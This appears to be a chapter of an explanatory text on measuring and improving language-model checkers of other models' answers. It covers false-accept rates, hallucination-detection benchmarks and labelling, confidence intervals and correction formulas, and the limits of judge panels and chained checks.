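Experiments can show what happens when the generator improves but the checker doesn't. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, studied a cascade, in which a cheap model answers every question, a checker reviews each answer, and a stronger model replaces any answer the checker rejects. They used mathematics problems because a program can compare a final answer with the known one. The checker saw the problem and the cheap model's whole solution but not the correct answer.

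Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, used a similar design on a larger scale. Fifteen models, GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, each served as both generator and checker. The study used 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 reasoning problems. Each checker wrote out its reasoning before it gave a verdict.

The table shows false-accept rates from the two studies. The third and fourth rows come from Zhou and colleagues, and the rest come from Rajput and colleagues.

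| Problems | Checker | Generator | Wrong answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 12% |
| School arithmetic | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 55% |
| Eight mathematics collections | Qwen2.5, 72 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 32% |
| Eight mathematics collections | Qwen2.5, 72 billion | Qwen3, 32 billion | 83% |
| Harder mathematics | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 42% |
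| Harder mathematics | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 5% |
| Harder mathematics | GPT-5 mini | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 9% |

On school arithmetic, GPT-4o-mini accepted a much larger share of the wrong answers when the generator was larger. The 95% confidence interval was 8% to 17% for the smallest generator and 44% to 66% for the 14-billion-parameter one. The rise seems to level off, since the rates for the three largest generators, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, were too close to rank.

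Mistakes in the program's marking may account for some of this rise. The program counted 67 of the largest generator's answers as wrong, apparently out of 300, which is surprisingly many for a 32-billion-parameter model on school arithmetic. If the program marked some correct answers as wrong, the checker was right to pass them. Such mistakes would distort the results most for generators that make few real errors.

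Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by adding a language model to recognise correct answers that their marking program missed, and they found the same trend. They also compared the generators on problems that all of them got wrong at least once, so the stronger generators weren't just failing on harder questions. The 83% in the table may be partly due to the checker and generator being similar, since both are Qwen models. But nearly all the checkers did worse on stronger generators' errors in all three subjects.

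A strong generator's errors may be harder to catch because they are less obvious. Weak generators often contradict themselves or make other easily spotted mistakes. A strong generator may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so the solution looks sound. When Zhou and colleagues had a separate model look for surface errors, it found fewer in the work of stronger generators.

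Fewer errors can get through despite a higher false-accept rate if the generator makes fewer errors. Suppose a weak generator gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong and a strong one gets 100 wrong. At the two rates in the table, the 72-billion-parameter checker would accept 128 of the weak generator's errors and 83 of the strong one's. The strong generator is still the better choice, but the check removes only 17 of its errors.

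### How much a stronger checker helps

In the last three rows of the table, a stronger checker makes a large difference. Zhou and colleagues found that the benefit depends on how hard the problems are. On problems of medium difficulty, models that solved more problems also judged answers better, with a correlation above 0.9. On hard problems, the stronger solvers were barely better at judging answers, and balanced accuracy in mathematics levelled off at about 65%.

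The two findings are compatible because "hard" means different things in the two studies. Zhou and colleagues' hard problems were ones that their models solved only 10% to 30% of the time on average, so most of the checkers probably couldn't solve them either. In Rajput and colleagues' study, the small generator often failed to solve the harder problems, but the stronger checkers could solve most of them. A stronger checker seems to help most when it is strong enough to solve the problem itself.

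Zhou and colleagues' checkers often tried to solve the problem themselves and then compared the results. A checker whose own solution was wrong could raise a false alarm by rejecting a correct answer. On the hard problems, the checker had made a mistake in its own solution in 39% of the false alarms. False alarms were therefore more common on harder problems, but the share of wrong answers that the checkers caught showed no clear link with difficulty.

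Rajput and colleagues argue that a strong checker cancels the cost savings a cascade is meant to provide. On 200 of the harder problems, the generator got 78 (39%) wrong. As the checker, GPT-4.1 passed only about four of the wrong answers, but it rejected 92 answers (46%) in all, including about 18 correct ones. The stronger model then had to answer those 92 questions.

Most of the rejections, however, are due to the generator's errors, since even a perfect checker would have rejected 39% of the answers. GPT-4.1 raised the rejection rate by 7 percentage points because its false alarms outnumbered the errors it missed, but with only 200 problems the real excess could be close to zero. The system also has to pay for a GPT-4.1 check on every question, including those the cheap model gets right.

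The harm from a weak checker is harder to notice. Rajput and colleagues also ran a cascade in which the same checker, GPT-4o-mini, estimated the error rate of the answers delivered to users. Its estimate stayed near 3% while the true error rate ranged from 14% to 32%. A checker that reviews the answers it passed will usually miss the same errors again for the same reason.

The true error rate changed because the team was also training the generator, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, on corrected versions of its rejected answers. They hoped it would improve and need fewer corrections, but it got worse. The training also failed with a smaller generator and with corrections from other models. Without training, about 13% of the delivered answers were wrong, so the checker's estimate was already far too low.

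Even successful training might leave many errors in place. If a share *q* of the generator's answers are wrong and the checker's false-accept rate is β, then a share *q*β of all answers are wrong but pass the check. Training doesn't act directly on these errors, because only rejected answers lead to corrections. In a simulation where *q* was initially 0.44 and β was 0.76, *q*β started at 0.33. Learning from the corrected errors also fixed some of the others, so the error rate of the delivered answers fell to 0.25, but it fell no further. None of the real generators improved, so this limit hasn't been tested outside the simulation.

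These results cover only mathematics and an older family of generator models, and each training result comes from a single run. Measuring the false-accept rates involved no training, so they don't vary with the training run, but each is based on at most about 200 wrong answers. Even so, the gap between an estimate of 3% and a true rate of 14% or more is too large to be due to chance.

### Small models checking proofs

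A proof states the reasons for its conclusion, so a checker can examine every step without having to find the proof. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared four open models of 20 to 122 billion parameters with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models judged AI-written proofs for problems at the level of the Mathematical Olympiad, an international school competition. Human experts had graded all the proofs.

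Averaged over three sets of instructions, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap is modest given how much better the leading models are at solving such problems, but almost all of it comes from missed flaws, the more dangerous kind of mistake. The small models missed flawed proofs more often than the leading models, by an average of 13.3 percentage points, while the two groups' average false-alarm rates differed by only 1.1 points. The small models were also less likely to give the same verdict three times in a row.

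Sometimes a small model repeated the proof's faulty reasoning and agreed with it. Other times it noticed that a step lacked a justification but supplied one itself and passed the proof. Naik and colleagues saw both failures in all the models. A more capable checker could also make the second mistake, because it is better at filling gaps.

One set of instructions told the models to go through the proof step by step. It made them reject many correct proofs and lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by up to 27 points, more than twice the gap between the best and worst models.

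The researchers then had an AI agent search for instructions that would help GPT-OSS-120B, one of the small models, find known errors in 140 flawed proofs. One of the 12 sets of instructions it produced told the model to repair the proof and to reject it if it needed any real repairs, so the model's habit of filling gaps helped it find them. In 137 of the proofs, the model found the right error with at least one of the 12 sets, but with the strictest set alone it did so in only 108.

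These numbers overstate how well the model checked proofs. A system that rejects a proof whenever any of 12 strict reviews finds a fault will also reject many correct proofs. Some of the instructions produced false-alarm rates of up to 37% on their own. The search also used the same 140 proofs that it was scored on. With Qwen3.5-35B, the 12 sets found errors in only 90 of the 140.

Naik and colleagues therefore built a more balanced system. It checks each proof 12 times, five times with general instructions and once with each of seven specialised sets, and accepts the proof if at least eight checks approve it. On one of the three collections of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, above the leading models' accuracy. The share of proofs that received a consistent verdict rose from 77% to 92%.

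The comparison is not quite even, since the small model had 12 attempts at each proof and the leading models had one. The leading models might also have improved with the same treatment. The result is still encouraging for someone who can't use a leading model. Much of the small models' weakness came from not looking for the right kinds of error, and better instructions can partly correct that.

### Knowledge, reasoning and reading

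How much a checker's weakness matters depends on what the check requires. If the checker has to judge an obscure fact from memory, missing knowledge is the most serious weakness, because thinking for longer doesn't supply the fact. When Davidson and colleagues increased the reasoning effort of GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, the models became no better overall at stating or judging facts, though GPT 5.4 became more willing to accept both true and false statements.

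A more capable checker can still catch fabrications that look wrong. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) tested five models on 346 fabricated figures without giving them the true values. Llama 3 70B caught 51%, GPT-4o 72% and Qwen3.5-397B 87%. The paper argues that even better models can't catch every fabrication, because a wrong figure of a plausible size doesn't look wrong. This is true of an isolated figure that the checker has never seen, but five models are too few to show where the limit is. These percentages also don't show how many correct figures a model would flag as wrong.

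Weak reasoning matters most when the checker has to solve the problem again. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested LLM judges against human labels on 1,200 model responses, including answers to finance questions. *Unpacking the Biases and Challenges of LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a summary of the study, reports that judges did poorly on questions they couldn't answer themselves. The judges agreed with the human labels much more often when they also received good answers written by people.

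A judge with a reference answer only has to check whether two answers agree, not work out the answer itself. This also avoids a mistake that Zhou and colleagues often saw, in which a checker compares a correct answer with its own wrong one. Users rarely have a reference answer to a new question, but a company that gets the same questions every day could have experts write one for each.

A small model with suitable training may be enough to check a claim if it has a relevant document or a reference answer. It can still make mistakes if it reads poorly and the text is long or the support is spread across several passages, or if it reasons poorly and the claim requires a calculation.

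A user can find out which weakness is causing the mistakes by giving the checker more help on cases where the truth is known. If the checker improves once it has the right document, it lacked knowledge. If it still fails with the document but improves with a worked solution, the reasoning was too hard for it. If it fails even when the prompt contains only the claim and the sentence that contradicts it, it can't read well enough for the job.

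## Testing a checker before relying on it

To find out why a checker fails, or how often, a user needs cases for which somebody has established the truth. Published scores are a poor substitute, because a checker's error rates change with the generator, the subject and the checker's own instructions. A test for a particular job has five steps:

1. Collect the generator's ordinary output on the kind of material the checker will see.
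2. Have people decide which claims are fabrications. They need the relevant evidence and should not see the checker's verdicts.
3. Set some of the labelled claims aside, and use only the rest to choose the checker, its instructions and its threshold.
4. Run the finished checker once on the claims set aside.
5. Report recall and the false-alarm rate separately, each with a confidence interval.

### Natural errors and errors written to order

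Most claims in ordinary output are accurate, so collecting a few hundred fabrications takes a lot of reading. Some researchers save time by asking a model to write false answers. HaluEval, a widely used test from 2023, includes 20,000 answers to questions about supplied passages, half of them wrong answers that GPT-3.5 wrote on request.

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, compared checkers on HaluEval and on two collections of natural errors, RAGTruth and their own TRIVIA+. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, by training it further on labelled examples from the collection it would check. They also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge the answers without this training.

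Their main measure is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. F1 depends on the share of claims that are fabrications, because precision does. A checker with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate has an F1 of 43% when 5% of the claims are fabrications and 84% when half of them are. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

| Checker | Collection | F1 | Recall | False-alarm rate |
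|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | HaluEval | 99.6% | 99% | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | RAGTruth | 67.1% | 70% | 9% |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | TRIVIA+ | 66.3% | 77% | 30% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | HaluEval | 82.5% | 87% | 24% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | RAGTruth | 61.7% | 86% | 21% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | TRIVIA+ | 69.4% | 82% | 29% |

The fine-tuned detector was almost perfect on HaluEval and much worse on the natural errors in RAGTruth and TRIVIA+. Some of the fall in F1 comes from the base rate, since only about 18% of the RAGTruth test answers and 35% of those in TRIVIA+ were false. If half had been false, as in HaluEval, the same error rates would have given F1 scores of 78% and 75%, so most of the fall comes from the detector's higher error rates on natural errors.

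Claude's F1 was 21 points lower on RAGTruth than on HaluEval, but its recall and false-alarm rate were nearly the same, so the difference in base rates explains the whole drop. HaluEval's deliberately written errors were no easier for Claude, which had not trained on them. The fine-tuned detector had probably learned to recognise how GPT-3.5 writes when asked to invent an answer. When Chen and colleagues mapped the answers by similarity, HaluEval's false answers were separate from the true ones, but in the other two collections they were mixed together.

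Natural errors can also be stranger than any a test writer would invent. For *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026), a computer scientist asked roughly thirty models for his biography and marked the mistakes himself. Grok-3 credited him with a tool called AstOrGen, when his tool is called Astor. A DeepSeek model credited him with a program that his former students had written without him. Few annotators other than him could have caught these errors.

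Monperrus also tested five models as judges, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, reached an F1 of 93%. But each judge received a list of the false facts he had already found across all the biographies. The score measures how well a model recognizes known errors in a text, so it doesn't show whether the model could find new ones.

### Getting the labels right

TRIVIA+ contains 3,224 answers to questions from five existing collections, each with a reference text. An unnamed commercial model, Gemma-7B and Mixtral 8x7B wrote the answers. To find more errors for the same amount of reading, Chen and colleagues kept only questions where the commercial model's answer shared few words with the correct one. This raised the share of unfaithful answers to 35% without changing any answer, but it may have left out errors that differ from the truth by a single word.

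Eighteen annotators labelled every sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned, or supplementary (making no relevant claim). An answer counted as unfaithful if any sentence was contradicted or not mentioned. The annotators had written instructions for borderline cases. For example, if an answer gave Pete Docter's job title at Pixar and the article gave only his name, they had to choose "not mentioned", even though the title was correct.

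After two rounds of training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time. When two agreed, they were right 89% of the time. At first, two people labelled each item, and up to four more joined when they disagreed. Chen and colleagues then removed the weakest annotators and had three people label each remaining item.

If annotators chose between two labels and made mistakes independently, a majority of three would be right 87% of the time and a majority of five 92%. In practice the gain is probably smaller, because a confusing passage can mislead several people in the same way.

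When fabrications are rare, even a small share of wrong labels can badly distort a test's results. Suppose 500 of 10,000 claims are fabrications, and annotators find all of them but also mark 2% of the sound claims as fabricated. That makes 690 claims labeled as fabrications. A perfect checker would flag only the 500 real ones, so its recall would appear to be 72%. Annotators can also overlook errors, as Peisakhovsky and colleagues found they often had in an older set of summaries. A checker that correctly flags those errors will appear to raise false alarms.

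It is therefore worth having someone recheck the items on which the checker and the annotators disagree, without knowing which verdict was the checker's. But correcting only these items will usually raise the checker's score, because the errors that both the checker and the annotators missed stay hidden. A sample of the items on which they agreed needs rechecking too.

### Documents as long as the real ones

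TRIVIA+ includes some reference texts that are much longer than those in earlier collections of this kind, at up to 94,000 characters. All six detectors that Chen and colleagues tested had a lower F1 on texts of more than 5,000 characters than on those under 1,000. F1 fell from 71% to 62% for Claude, from 73% to 50% for the fine-tuned detector, and from 74% to 51% for a version of SelfCheckGPT, which compares an answer with newly sampled answers.

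The base rate also differed, with about 40% of the answers based on short texts unfaithful, compared with 28% of those based on long ones. Even if the detectors' error rates stayed the same, that difference would lower their F1 by 8 or 9 points, which could explain all of Claude's fall but less than half of the fall for each of the other two detectors. The fine-tuned detector was also at a disadvantage because its training left out the longest 16% of the examples to save memory.

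Some checkers can't run on long documents, a problem that a test on short articles would not reveal. ReDeEP, a method that reads a model's internal activity, ran out of memory on 14% to 22% of the TRIVIA+ test answers, depending on the size of the model.

### Labels written by another model

Human labels are expensive, so many researchers have a model write them. Chen and colleagues measured the effect by scoring the same detectors against both human labels and a commercial model's labels. The table gives the F1 scores.

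| Detector | Against the model's labels | Against human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude with three corrected examples | 92.9% | 69.2% |
| Claude with automatically improved instructions | 91.2% | 67.0% |
| SelfCheckGPT with samples from Claude | 76.3% | 67.5% |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 70.8% | 66.3% |

The model that wrote the labels and the plain Claude judge had the same instructions and the same accuracy, 74.9%, so they were apparently the same model. The 92.9% therefore mostly shows that Claude agrees with itself when given three more examples. The score inflation is smaller for detectors that are less like the labeller, and smallest for the fine-tuned Mistral model. Any labeller and detector that share mistakes will produce some inflation.

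Random mistakes in the labels have the opposite effect. When Chen and colleagues flipped 15% of the human labels at random, Claude's F1 with three examples fell from 69% to 61%. Even a perfect detector would have matched only 85% of those labels. Inaccurate labels can therefore make a checker look better or worse, depending on whether it makes the same mistakes as the labeller.

### Labels based on shared words

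For questions with a known answer, a program can write the labels by comparing the words in the model's answer with those in the known one. Many studies of hallucination detection have used ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that the two answers share in the same order. It calculates an F1 score from the share of each answer that this sequence covers. If the score is below 0.3, the model's answer counts as a hallucination.

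Suppose a question asks when BSkyB launched its digital service, and the reference answer is "1998". The correct reply "BSkyB launched its digital service in 1998" scores only 0.25 because just one of its seven words matches the reference, so it counts as a hallucination. If the reference is "1 October 1998", the wrong answer "1 October 1994" scores 0.67 and counts as correct.

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) compared labels from ROUGE-L and GPT-4o-mini with human judgments on 200 answers from Mistral-7B. People agreed with only 40% of ROUGE-L's "false" labels, compared with 74% of those from GPT-4o-mini, which, like ROUGE-L, had the reference answers. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so both figures would probably be higher on ordinary answers.

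Janiak and colleagues then scored six detectors against both kinds of label. On Mistral's answers to real Google queries, a detector based on word probabilities had an AUROC of 0.85 with ROUGE-L labels but 0.58 with GPT-4o-mini's. They report this as a 45.9% drop, dividing the difference by the lower score. Divided by the higher score, the drop is 31%.

The inflation varied by model. Averaged over three sets of questions, semantic entropy's score fell from 0.78 to 0.71 for Mistral but barely changed for Llama 3.1 8B (0.75 and 0.76). The larger falls are probably related to answer length. ROUGE-L penalises long answers, so a detector that mainly responds to length can appear to detect errors. Measures of answer length alone did about as well as some of the sophisticated detectors.

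### Comparing detectors on the same answers

Even with good labels, scores from different studies are hard to compare. In Janiak and colleagues' tests, semantic entropy averaged 0.76 on Llama 3.1 8B across three sets of questions, with ten samples per question. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same method on the same model with eight sets of questions and five samples per question, and the average was 0.62. GPT-4o-mini wrote the labels in both studies.

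The OpenHalDet benchmark removes such differences by giving every detector the same stored answers, samples and labels. It covers 16 detectors and 17 datasets, including summaries, arithmetic, programming and the use of software tools. Four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters wrote most of the answers.

No type of detector was best everywhere. For Llama 3.2 3B, detectors that used only the text averaged an AUROC of 0.661, those that also used word probabilities averaged 0.665, and those that used the model's internal activity averaged 0.659. Scores varied much more within a type, with two detectors that both use internal activity scoring 0.75 and 0.57. They also varied by task, as one trained probe reached 0.93 on Llama 3.1 8B's use of tools but only 0.67 on its summaries.

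Small differences between detectors in OpenHalDet's results deserve little weight. None of its more than 500 main scores is below 0.5, the score expected from guessing, although many detectors scored close to that and some should have fallen below it by chance. The scoring may have reversed a detector's output whenever that gave a better result, which a user without labels could not do. Two different detectors also have identical scores on four of the eight tasks for Qwen3-8B, which looks like a copying error. The benchmark is more useful for choosing a few detectors to test than for picking the best one.

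### Keeping test items away from tuning

A user who tries ten thresholds or sets of instructions on the same items and reports the best result will overstate the checker's accuracy, because some of the ten will have done well by luck. The final score must therefore come from a separate set of items that was not used to make these choices. All claims from one document should go in the same set, or the checker may be tested on passages that were already used to tune it.

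Chen and colleagues broke this rule for the detectors that needed a threshold. They chose the threshold with the highest F1 on the test answers because the base rate differed between their test and validation data, and they acknowledge that these detectors' scores may be too high. Claude gave a verdict without a threshold, so it did not have this advantage, but it still had a higher F1 on TRIVIA+ than the fine-tuned detector. This strengthens their conclusion that a simple LLM judge is hard to beat on natural errors.

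### How many labelled errors a test needs

The uncertainty in recall depends on the number of fabrications in the test, however many sound claims it also contains. The table assumes that the checker catches 80% of the fabrications. The last column shows how many claims people would have to label to find the number of fabrications in each row if 5% of claims are fabricated.

| Fabrications in the test | 95% confidence interval for recall | Claims to label |
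|---|---|---|
| 20 | 58% to 92% | 400 |
| 50 | 67% to 89% | 1,000 |
| 100 | 71% to 87% | 2,000 |
| 200 | 74% to 85% | 4,000 |
| 400 | 76% to 84% | 8,000 |
| 1,500 | 78% to 82% | 30,000 |

About 200 fabrications are enough to tell a checker with 80% recall from one with 70%, but detecting a smaller gap takes more. The TRIVIA+ test set has about 224 unfaithful answers, so the difference between Claude's recall of 82% and the fine-tuned detector's 77% could be chance. Even if a checker catches all 30 fabrications in a small test, its actual false-accept rate could still be as high as 10%.

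These intervals assume that the claims are independent. If one misunderstanding produced five false claims in the same answer, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to five. The bootstrap is a simple remedy. It draws whole answers at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, calculates recall on that sample, and does this a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the results gives the interval.

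Labelling only the flagged claims can't measure a checker's recall, the share of all fabrications it catches, because it doesn't reveal the ones the checker missed. Suppose a checker flags 1,350 of 10,000 claims, and 400 of those are fabrications. If people label 400 of the 8,650 passed claims and find five fabrications, the best estimate is that the checker missed about 108 in total. Because that estimate rests on only five cases, recall could be anywhere from about 60% to 90%.

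A better way to save labour is to label a larger share of the claims where errors are likely, such as those about obscure people, and weight the results to correct for this. If people label half of the claims about obscure people and a tenth of the rest, each labelled claim counts as two in the first group and as ten in the second. Without this weighting, the results describe an unusually difficult set of claims, as they did in FaithBench.

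### Correcting a measured rate

People often use a checker to estimate how often a generator fabricates. The share of claims the checker flags is a poor estimate, because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed errors. The checker can't correct this by checking its own results. When Rajput and colleagues tried this, the estimate stayed near 3% while the true rate was at least 14%.

If the checker's error rates are known, a short formula corrects the figure. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. With base rate *b*, recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f*, the share of claims that the checker flags is *p* = *rb* + *f*(1 − *b*). Solving for *b* gives:

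- true rate = (*p* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

If a checker with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate flags 1,350 of 10,000 claims (13.5%), the true fabrication rate is (13.5 − 10) / (80 − 10), or 5%. If its recall is instead 60%, the same flags imply a fabrication rate of (13.5 − 10) / (60 − 10), or 7%.

The estimate is more sensitive to errors in the false-alarm rate. If that rate is really 12%, the estimate falls to 2.2%, and if it is 8%, the estimate rises to 7.6%. A 2-point change in the false-alarm rate moves the estimate more than a 20-point change in recall, because 95% of the claims are sound and can produce false alarms.

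Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to include this uncertainty in a confidence interval. Suppose the checker has judged *n* claims, and people have separately labelled *k* fabrications and *m* sound claims to measure its error rates. Then, approximately:

- variance of the estimate = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *b*²*r*(1 − *r*)/*k* + (1 − *b*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*m*] / (*r* − *f*)²

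The 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this variance on either side of the estimate. With 10,000 judged claims, 200 labelled fabrications and 200 labelled sound claims, the estimate is 5% plus or minus 5.7 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to almost 11%. Uncertainty about false alarms accounts for 97% of the variance, so labelling 2,000 sound claims instead of 200 shrinks the margin to 2.1 points. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot sample first, then using the results to decide how many more claims of each kind to label.

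But labelling 400 random claims and ignoring the checker would also give a margin of 2.1 points, so someone who only wants to know how often a generator fabricates may not need the correction. The correction is more useful when the checker's error rates are already known from an earlier test and still apply.

### Error rates belong to a checker and a generator together

A checker's measured recall and false-alarm rate can be reused for a new batch of claims with a different base rate, as long as the two rates stay the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that they may change when the generator changes. He measured recall minus the false-alarm rate, which is 0 for a checker that guesses and 1 for a perfect one.

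Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B judged answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology questions, Gemma 4 scored 0.18 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.53 on Qwen's. On mathematics, its scores were nearly equal, at 0.64 and 0.67. A preference for Gemma models can't fully explain the difference in biology, because Mistral Large also did much worse on Gemma 3's answers (0.09) than on Qwen's (0.38).

The correction formula divides by this difference, so a poor checker magnifies errors in the flagged rate. When the difference is 0.18, an error of one point in the flagged rate becomes 5.6 points in the estimate, compared with 1.4 points at 0.70. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using the same error rates for both generators gave a confident result that put the wrong generator ahead.

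A company that switches to a new generator should test its checker again, even if the checker hasn't changed. Fiedler recommends measuring the checker's error rates for each generator before sharing them across generators, but this requires many of the human labels that sharing was meant to save.

### How many human labels a judge can save

Combining the checker's verdicts with human labels for a random sample of claims gives a safer estimate of a generator's error rate. The checker judges all the claims, people label the sample, and the average difference between their labels and the checker's verdicts on that sample is used to correct the overall figure. For example, a checker might flag 13.5% of all claims and 14% of the sample, while people find that 5.5% of the sample are fabrications. The checker's rate is 8.5 points too high in the sample, so the corrected estimate for all claims is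 13.5 − 8.5, or 5%.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on how much human labeling such methods can save. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, using the judge helps at most as much as multiplying the number of human labels by 1 / (1 − ρ²), no matter how many claims the judge reviews. The limit applies to every method whose estimates are right on average, provided that people label a random sample and all verdicts are simply right or wrong.

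They also proved that ρ² is at most 0.5 when the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the generator's answers are. The multiplier is then at most 2, so such a judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

The checker with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate falls under this limit because its verdicts are right 89.5% of the time, while 95% of the generator's claims are sound. Its ρ² is about 0.20 and the multiplier is 1.25, so 400 human labels combined with the checker's verdicts give the same precision as 500 labels alone. The condition compares only these two percentages, not the models' general ability. Even a much stronger model can fall under the limit when the generator rarely errs, because the checker's false alarms can easily outnumber the generator's mistakes.

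Dorner and colleagues calculated the multiplier for real models on multiple-choice questions and on comparisons of chatbot answers. It was nearly always below 2, often well below, even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama 3 70B. It went clearly above 2 only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was somewhat higher when the judge gave probabilities instead of plain verdicts.

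A judge can save more labels when judging is much easier than answering, which may be the case when it has the source document or a reference answer. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the generator, the limit on the multiplier rises from 2 to 4, so the judge could save up to three-quarters of the labels. Someone still has to label enough claims to find out whether the judge is that accurate.

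## Combining checks and acting on a flag

If one checker misses too many fabrications, a user can add others and take a majority vote. How much this helps depends on whether the checkers miss the same fabrications. Suppose three checkers each miss 20%. The majority vote misses about 10% if their mistakes are independent, but still misses 20% if all three miss the same fabrications.

### How many votes a panel is worth

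*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model decided whether one sentence entailed another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and a model's answer counted as wrong if it differed from their most common label.

Kohli calculated how strongly each two judges' errors were correlated, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average was 0.391. With *k* judges and an average correlation φ, a formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent votes:

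- effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

The average error of this panel's nine judges varies as much as that of 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation of 0.391 could never raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for its best member, Qwen3-32B. In a simulation where the judges' errors were independent, the majority was right about 94% of the time. On two other collections, the panel was 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points less accurate than its best member. But without labelled examples, you can't tell which member is best, and the panel beat the average judge, which was right on about 68% of the original pairs.

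All nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 pairs, and that verdict was right 91% of the time. When they disagreed, the majority was right only 63% of the time. Agreement is therefore a useful sign, but all nine judges were wrong on 9% of the unanimous pairs, which would almost never happen if judges of this accuracy made their errors independently.

People also disagreed about many of these pairs, because Kohli chose as many contentious ones as easy ones, so some of the "errors" are readings that many people share. That disagreement probably doesn't explain most of the correlation, since the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. It was worth 2.0 votes on a different task, choosing the better of two responses.

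*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) also had models choose between two responses. Its ten judges were five small open models, each given two different instructions. The average correlation between judges was 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent votes. Three stronger judges from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) had a correlation of 0.56 and were worth only 1.4 votes. This is in line with other evidence that more accurate models share more of their mistakes.

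A panel with a higher number of effective votes isn't always more accurate. A majority vote of the three strong judges was right 93.3% of the time. A panel of eleven weak and strong judges had 3.8 effective votes but was right only 91.5% of the time, because the weak judges could outvote the strong ones. Hossain and colleagues also tried two rules that gave less weight to judges with similar errors, but neither beat a plain majority vote on eight collections of factual claims.

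Letting models discuss their answers isn't a reliable fix either. Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, compared single models with groups of copies of the same model. Only 12 of 36 comparisons showed a clear difference in hallucination rate, and in eight of those the group's rate was higher. Increasing the groups from three members to seven made little difference.

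### Passing several checks in a row

A system can also run checks one after another and release an answer only if it passes them all. If each check misses 30% of errors, and the checks are independent, two checks together miss 9% and five miss 0.2%. But the errors that survive one check tend to be hard to catch, so later checks will probably miss more than 30% of them.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) models this by giving each error its own chance of passing a check. In the table, half the answers are correct before any checks, a check passes 30% of errors on average, and no check rejects a correct answer. In the last column, two verdicts on the same error have a correlation of 0.3.

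| Checks passed | Correct answers, independent checks | Correct answers, correlated checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

After five checks, the error rate is about 20 times as high as someone who assumed independence would expect.

If some errors pass every check, reliability has a ceiling. Let *p* be the share of answers that are correct before any checking, and *b* the share of errors that always pass. Then, however many checks there are:

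- share of released answers that are correct ≤ *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers are correct, and a fifth of the 200 errors pass every check, however many are run. Even if the checks remove all the other errors and no correct answers, 40 of the remaining 840 answers are wrong, so reliability can't exceed about 95%.

Extra checks can do harm because real checkers also reject correct answers. In one of Han's examples, a check passes 67% of correct answers and 30% of errors on average. The share of released answers that are correct rises from 50% to 79% after five checks, then falls to 62% after twenty. In this example, errors that nearly always pass are more common than correct answers that nearly always pass, so a long series of checks removes correct answers faster than errors.

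Han tested this theory only on synthetic data. A user can find out whether it applies by running a checker twice on each of the generator's known errors. A checker that passes 30% of the errors on each run would pass 9% on both runs if its verdicts were independent. If it passes 15% on both, the correlation between its verdicts is about 0.3. When the correlation is high, Han recommends changing the model or the source of evidence instead of adding more checks.

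### Checks that use different evidence

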